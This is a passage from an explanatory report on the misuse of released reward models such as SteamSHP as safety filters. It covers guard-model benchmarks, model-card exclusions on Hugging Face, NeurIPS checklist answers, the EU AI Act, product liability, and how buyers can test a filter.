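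Separate scorers require harm labels and a second model to run, and they no longer restrict use once released, because a user can download only the helpfulness scorer. A publisher could instead train one model to output only the product of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Someone who used it as a filter would block many harmless but unhelpful comments, but clearly unsafe text would score near zero and rarely get through. This would be much less dangerous than using SteamSHP as a filter. No released scorer is known to work this way.

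### Releasing a guard model beside the scorer

Most people who turn a helpfulness scorer into a filter presumably just want a filter, and a publisher can point them to a better one, such as a guard model. A guard model takes a prompt, a response or both, sometimes with a written policy, and returns a verdict such as "harmful" or "unharmful".

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is a good example of how to state the scope of downloadable guard models. OpenAI recommends the two models for classifying content against a policy and "not as the core functionality with which end users interact". It also tested the use it advises against, because someone may try it anyway. Used as a chatbot, the 20b model avoided unsafe output in 65.7% of difficult conversations about violent wrongdoing, compared with 74.4% for the general model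 it came from. Stanford NLP could similarly print SteamSHP's RewardBench result next to its warning about that model.

The two models do reasonably well at their intended task. Both have an F1 score of 82.9% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and the 20b model gets 79.9% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries. The 20b model gets 43.6% on a harder internal test, which counts an answer as correct only if it is right under several policies at once. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that these models are too slow to run on all content. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a similar model should examine.

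The guard models of 2026 are often much smaller. The table gives average F1 scores for detecting harmful responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) is the source for gpt-oss-safeguard's score, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) for HaloGuard's, and *GLiGuard* (2026) for the other three. The test sets differ, and HaloGuard's and GLiGuard's developers tested their own models, so small gaps mean little.

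| Guard model | Parameters | F1 on harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6% |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 82.7% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21 billion | 81.8% |

Results for one model can also vary a lot between test sets. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scores 90.8% on PKU's SafeRLHF data but 71.5% on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial conversations. The choice of policy probably matters too. *YuFeng-XGuard* gave the model the standards written for labelling its own guard's training data. A newer guard can also score lower than an older one. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 65.5% for Llama Guard 4 at spotting harmful prompts and 68.8% for Llama Guard 3.

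Over-blocking is the main drawback for honest users. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of benign prompts in a test of over-refusal. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances, flagging 9.1% of safe prompts and missing 9.6% of unsafe ones. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. Judging the final answers of reasoning models was much harder, and PolyGuard-8B's F1 score on that task was only 29.9%.

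A guard can have a flaw similar to the helpfulness scorer's. Lenin and colleagues gave an early version of HaloGuard pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly because it was mostly judging the prompt. In its training data, nearly 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first word, so the guard could do well without using the rest of the response. The developers added 106,043 examples built around these mistakes and averaged the old and new weights. F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false alarms fell by 38%. Publishers who recommend a guard should check that it passes this kind of test.

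A guard is still a far better choice than a helpfulness scorer, and running one no longer has to take much compute. GLiGuard, for example, is about the size of the small chatbot that Pant tested. But no study has measured whether recommending a guard reduces misuse of the scorer.

### Careless and determined users

| Measure | Careless user | Determined user | Trial on reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
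| Comparison-only output | Stopped, unless the card gives a workaround | Not stopped | In use, but untested as a safeguard |
| Random offset for each prompt | Probably stopped | Not stopped | None known |
| Abstention | Sometimes stopped | Not stopped | Yes, but not as a block on harmful prompts |
| Non-transferable learning | Probably stopped | Delayed by retraining | None known |
| Gated download | Warned | Not stopped | Effect on misuse unmeasured |
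| Hosted, ranking only | Stopped | Hindered, if the weights stay private | None known |
| Single score for helpfulness × safety | Gets a filter that over-blocks | Little to gain | Used in training, not in a known release |
| Guard model beside the scorer | Has a better option | Not stopped | Effect on misuse unmeasured |

No measure reliably stops a determined user who has the weights. This matters less for a helpfulness scorer than for a model that can do serious damage, because the user gains only a bad filter. Protections are better designed for careless users, and the easiest approach is to publish a comparison-only model, leave out instructions for scoring single responses, and link to a tested guard model above the sample code.

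## What hosting platforms, reviewers and regulators can do

Most people who download SteamSHP probably get it from Hugging Face, either on the model's page or through code that fetches it by name. Hugging Face could therefore show Stanford NLP's warning about toxicity to many people who would otherwise miss it, but its software currently has no way to detect the warning.

### What Hugging Face requires, recommends and removes

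Hugging Face lets people publish a model without a card or a licence, and many do. It recommends a card, but publishers can leave the template's "Out-of-Scope Use" entry blank or delete it.

A card starts with a header of labelled fields that software can read, followed by ordinary prose. The header has fields for the licence, the training datasets and the base model (the model the publisher started from), but no standard field for intended or excluded uses. Hugging Face takes the licence label on each page from this header, as Jewitt and colleagues describe. Stanford's warning is a sentence in the prose, so Hugging Face can't copy it to a derived model's page or compare it with what someone is building.

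Hugging Face removes some models. Its content policy bans material such as malware and harassment, and in 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on an abusive message board, after the developer used it to post there. Rights holders can also force removals. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance had Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, taken down, as Jewitt and colleagues recount. Neither the content policy nor a copyright complaint would apply to a helpfulness scorer offered as a toxicity filter, because the uploader means no harm and no copyright owner has a reason to complain. Removal would be excessive anyway, since a notice on the page might be enough.

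Some evidence suggests that a platform's conventions affect what publishers do. Jewitt and colleagues cite research that found incomplete licence information for 7% to 15% of packages in three large software registries. In their own audit, nearly all the permissively labelled models on Hugging Face lacked the licence text. The two studies measured different things, so they can only be compared roughly. But tools for ordinary software routinely read licence files, which gives developers a reason to include them.

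### An exclusion that follows the model

A publisher could state an exclusion in the header, in a form like this:

```
excluded_uses:
  - task: toxicity-detection
    reason: trained only on judgements of helpfulness
    lifted_by: retraining on judgements of harm, with test results
```

Hugging Face would have to add the field, but it already has much of what it needs to make the field useful. It uses the base-model entries to draw a family tree for each model. Publishers can also use another field to name a newer version of a model, which the old model's page then links to.

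Suppose a developer fine-tunes SteamSHP on comments from a gaming forum and uploads the result as a toxicity detector, naming SteamSHP as the base model. Hugging Face's software could follow that link to SteamSHP's exclusion and match it to the new model's stated task. It would warn the developer during the upload and show visitors a notice until the developer either changed the task or recorded the harm labels and test results that lift the exclusion. Anyone who later built on the new model would get the same warning, even if they had never heard of SteamSHP.

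This works only where publishers declare what they built on. Jewitt and colleagues started with 152,246 models, nearly all with at least one "like", and could link 39,942 (26%) to a training dataset, even counting datasets declared for a model's ancestors. Publishers gave 12,514 different dataset names, of which the researchers could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the site. So if Anthropic added an exclusion to HH-RLHF against training chatbots to imitate its responses, it would probably miss many of the models it was meant to cover.

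Exact copies are easier to find. Hugging Face stores a hash of each large file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Hugging Face could find unlabelled copies of ArmoRM and attach the model's terms to them. This fails once someone trains a copy further, because training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

Naming the tasks is harder. Hugging Face's "text classification" label is too broad to trigger a useful warning, because it can cover a toxicity detector, a sentiment classifier and a reward model. Publishers would need a shared list of narrower tasks, and no list could capture Stanford's phrase "or for a similar purpose". Some publishers might also exclude dozens of tasks to protect themselves, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

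A notice on a web page also doesn't reach developers who load the model from code. Hugging Face's software library could print the exclusion the first time a program loads SteamSHP. The library can't distinguish between permitted and excluded uses, so people who use the model properly would see the message too. One line of text seems a minor inconvenience, although no one appears to have tested whether the message would change what developers do.

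### Bills of materials and licence checkers

Companies that buy software increasingly ask for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, can represent a whole chain from dataset to application, but according to Jewitt and colleagues "nothing populates them automatically". Tools that build these lists for ordinary software read the files where programmers declare dependencies, but a model's training data appears in tags on Hugging Face, and an application's use of the model may appear only in a line of code on GitHub.

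Both formats let a company describe a model's limitations in free text, so it could paste in Stanford's warning. Software could then display the warning but would not detect that the product violates it, unless the product's description used matching terms. In practice, such inventories rarely include even a model's intended use.

A bill of materials would still help outsiders by naming the reward model. If it lists SteamSHP as part of a chatbot's safety system, an auditor can look up the model card. The auditor can't do that if the company says only that it uses "an AI safety filter".

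LicenseRec, a prototype by Jewitt and colleagues, checks whether the licences along a chain are compatible. It treats each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions, and reports a conflict when one licence requires something that another forbids. It suggests a fix by finding the licences compatible with every upstream component and ranking them by how often developers use them.

LicenseRec found at least one workable licence for 86.4% of conflicts between a model and an application, and for 78.0% of those between a dataset and a model. It also reports that 14.2% of the dataset-to-model conflicts could not be resolved, which leaves about 8% unexplained. These figures don't measure whether developers would adopt the licences. Conflicts with no workable licence usually come from terms that a new licence can't satisfy, such as a ban on commercial use in the training data.

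For a toxicity tool built on SteamSHP, LicenseRec would compare the model's "Apache-2.0" label with the tool's own licence, perhaps "MIT", and correctly report no conflict. It works from licence labels, so it would miss the model card's warning against this use. Even if Stanford moved the warning into a binding licence, LicenseRec would check only whether the tool's licence preserved the term, so a developer could pass the check and still run the forbidden toxicity filter.

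A language model could compare the prose with a description of the application and flag a mismatch. It could also draft entries for the missing header field from existing cards. The publisher should check each draft, because the AI-written summary of SteamSHP on GitCode left out the warning.

### What authors tell reviewers

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a 16-question checklist when they submit a paper, answering each question with yes, no or not applicable and a short justification. Two of the questions come close to scope restrictions. One is whether the authors name and respect the licence and terms of use of the models and data they used. The other is whether they describe safeguards for releasing anything with "a high risk for misuse", such as a language model or an image generator.

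Three papers on reward models show how authors answer. Sun and colleagues first posted theirs in March 2025, and its scorer outputs a range of likely scores for each response. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) are about process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

| Paper | Safeguards for risky releases | Licences and terms of use |
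|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, general scorer | Not applicable, "no such potential for misuse" | Yes, everything is "properly credited" |
| Sun and colleagues, *FreePRM* | Not applicable, no such risks | Not applicable, no existing assets used |
| Bao and colleagues, *SPRM* | Not applicable, no high-risk generative model or scraped dataset released | Yes, citations credit the sources |

None of the three checklist answers on licences names a licence, although the guidelines tell authors to name one for each asset. The answer in *FreePRM* is also wrong, because the researchers did use existing assets. They trained a released Qwen model on problems from Math-Shepherd, a public dataset.

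The answers on safeguards are easier to defend. People are unlikely to use a scorer for mathematical reasoning as a toxicity filter, and even a general reward model is less dangerous than the examples in the question. But "no such potential for misuse" is too strong for the general scorer. Sun and colleagues report 76.8% accuracy on RewardBench's safety section, so anyone using it to pick the safer response would often get the wrong one. They also answered "not applicable" to the separate question about social impact, although the guidelines call for authors to consider unintentional misuse.

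These three papers show that authors can complete the checklist without looking up any model's intended use. Because the papers were hand-picked, they can't show how common such answers are.

NeurIPS could add a question such as: "Did you use each released model for a purpose its publisher supports, and if not, what evidence shows that it works for yours?" This question would have led Pant to Anthropic's advice before training a chatbot on HH-RLHF. It would not have caught the doubtful cut-off in the same study, because OpenAssistant recommends its scorer for detecting toxic responses on the model card. Reviewers should therefore ask for evidence for safety uses even when the publisher recommends them. Lambert and colleagues could easily answer that they ran SteamSHP on harmful prompts to measure how badly it does.

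The NeurIPS checklist guidelines already tell authors who release a model to document its training, licence and limitations. NeurIPS could add excluded uses to that list, so that authors write the restriction while they still remember what was in the training data. This looks more useful than adding a seventeenth question to the checklist, which might well get the same one-line answers as the other sixteen and which companies that build filters in private would never see.

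### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems largely by what they are for. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

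Stanford foresaw that people might use a helpfulness scorer to detect toxicity, so that use is clearly foreseeable, but this has few legal consequences for Stanford. Under the Act's preamble, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface, so SteamSHP on its own is probably not an AI system. Most duties concerning purpose and misuse also apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act defines through a list of sensitive uses, such as marking students' work, and through rules for safety components in regulated products.

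A company can take on those duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose a vendor sells an online service that ranks forum replies by helpfulness, and a toymaker uses it as the safety filter in a talking toy. If this makes the service high-risk, the toymaker counts as its provider under Article 25. The toymaker then has to manage the risks, test the system, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

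Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the vendor, as the original provider, must hand over technical documentation, give access for testing and disclose "known limitations and failure modes". None of this applies if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives vendors a good reason to publish an exclusion, but it leaves a toymaker who ignores the exclusion with no right under this rule to learn why the vendor wrote it.

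Stanford's warning is about a task, toxicity detection, while the exception is about turning a system into a high-risk one. A vendor who copied Stanford's sentence might not qualify for the exception, so it would be safer to exclude both the task and any change that makes the system high-risk.

The Act also mostly exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have transparency duties. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system normally have to agree in writing on what information they will provide, but those who publish components under free and open-source licences are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the toymaker had used SteamSHP, Stanford would therefore not have to give it any information beyond the public card.

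These exemptions don't cover the toymaker, which has the same duties whether it paid for the scorer or downloaded it free. They also may not cover a publisher whose licence forbids certain uses, because such a licence may not count as free and open-source, as with general-purpose models.

### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems shortly before most of the rules were due to apply. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices.

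One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the part of the Act it covers, but no official standard yet covers how to test a filter.

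### A children's chatbot with the wrong filter

Suppose a firm sells a chatbot in the EU to children aged 8 to 12 and blocks every reply that SteamSHP scores below 0.85. The firm never trained the scorer on harm or tested it on harmful replies. Whether the AI Act covers the filter depends on what else the product does.

| Product | Do the Act's rules reach the filter? | From |
|---|---|---|
| General chat app | Probably not | No date |
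| Chatbot that schools use to mark pupils' work | Yes, as part of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot inside a toy | Yes, if the filter is a safety component and the toy needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Chat app that also generates realistic images | Partly, through the ban on intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |

The general chat app is the most likely product and the least regulated. Since 2 August 2026 the firm has had to make sure children know they are talking to an AI, but the Act sets no standard for how well the firm's filter must work. A chatbot for children doesn't automatically count as high-risk under the Act.

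The firm might try to avoid the rules by describing the toy's filter as "quality control", because the amended Act excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. But the Act also treats any system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the company calls it. The filter would probably meet that test if a failure let through instructions for self-harm, but might not if it only let through an insult.

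A European Union ban applies more directly to the image generator. It covers systems that would foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people, unless they have adequate safeguards against doing so without consent. Filtering can be one of these safeguards, but it has to match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A helpfulness scorer that screened the children's image requests would be very unlikely to qualify.

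Product liability law could matter sooner for the general chat app. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

The Directive fits the firm's case quite well. A court deciding whether the chatbot is defective would consider the needs of its intended users, who are children. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court also considers any failure to do so, and the firm bought or built the filter for that purpose. The firm can't shift the blame to Stanford, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects.

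Stanford's warning would help the child's family. In many EU countries a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would probably fail here, because the warning is on a public page and SteamSHP had poor safety results on RewardBench.

The Directive also makes private filters easier to examine. Once the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the scorer's name, the cut-off and any test results. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.

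Even so, most failures of the filter would not lead to a successful claim. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so a child who was merely upset by an abusive reply would get no compensation. The family would also have to show that a reply that a working filter should have blocked caused the injury. A version of the app that was already on sale before the cut-off date falls under the older rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. However, a substantial update can count as a new release.

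### What a buyer or auditor could ask for

A school that buys the chatbot can ask for evidence before signing, without waiting for any of these rules. It can also borrow a good principle from the AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to set measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose, then test against them.

| Evidence to request | What the firm could show for SteamSHP |
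|---|---|
| Name, version and card of the scorer | A card that advises against this use |
| What the people who labelled the data judged | Helpfulness only |
| Share of harmful replies caught at a stated false-alarm rate | Nothing, unless it ran its own test |
| Results on children's topics and slang | Nothing, unless it ran its own test |
| Results when testers try to get past the filter | Nothing, unless it ran its own test |
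| A new test after each change to the chatbot, scorer or cut-off | A promise |

The first two requests take almost no effort and would reveal the problem with this filter. For a general-purpose scorer from Skywork or NVIDIA, the school also needs test results, because the model card may neither support nor exclude safety filtering.

An auditor could begin with 20 dangerous requests, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and check whether the reward model scores the refusal higher. SteamSHP-XL would most likely do so for at most one of the 20, judging by its RewardBench results. A model that fails this badly is unfit for the job, but one that passes still needs a test of its cut-off score.

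The size of that test matters. Suppose the filter catches all n harmful replies in a random sample. The highest miss rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 30 harmful replies produces no misses, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 harmful replies with no misses. The same calculation applies to false alarms, so a firm that claims to block fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless replies needs to test about 3,000 without blocking any. The examples should also be varied, since 300 rewordings of one insult show little about how well bullying or self-harm is detected. The firm should choose its cut-off using different examples from those in the test.

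The school could put the results in the contract, require the firm to report any change of scorer, and reserve the right to repeat the test. Jewitt and colleagues similarly advise rights holders to back up a restrictive licence with contract terms or gated access, because the label alone rarely survives. A contract helps because the school and the firm have both agreed to it, and the school can stop paying.

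Large buyers such as school districts have the most power to insist on a test report. A parent who downloads the app for one child can't, and would have to rely on an app store or an independent tester to ask for one.
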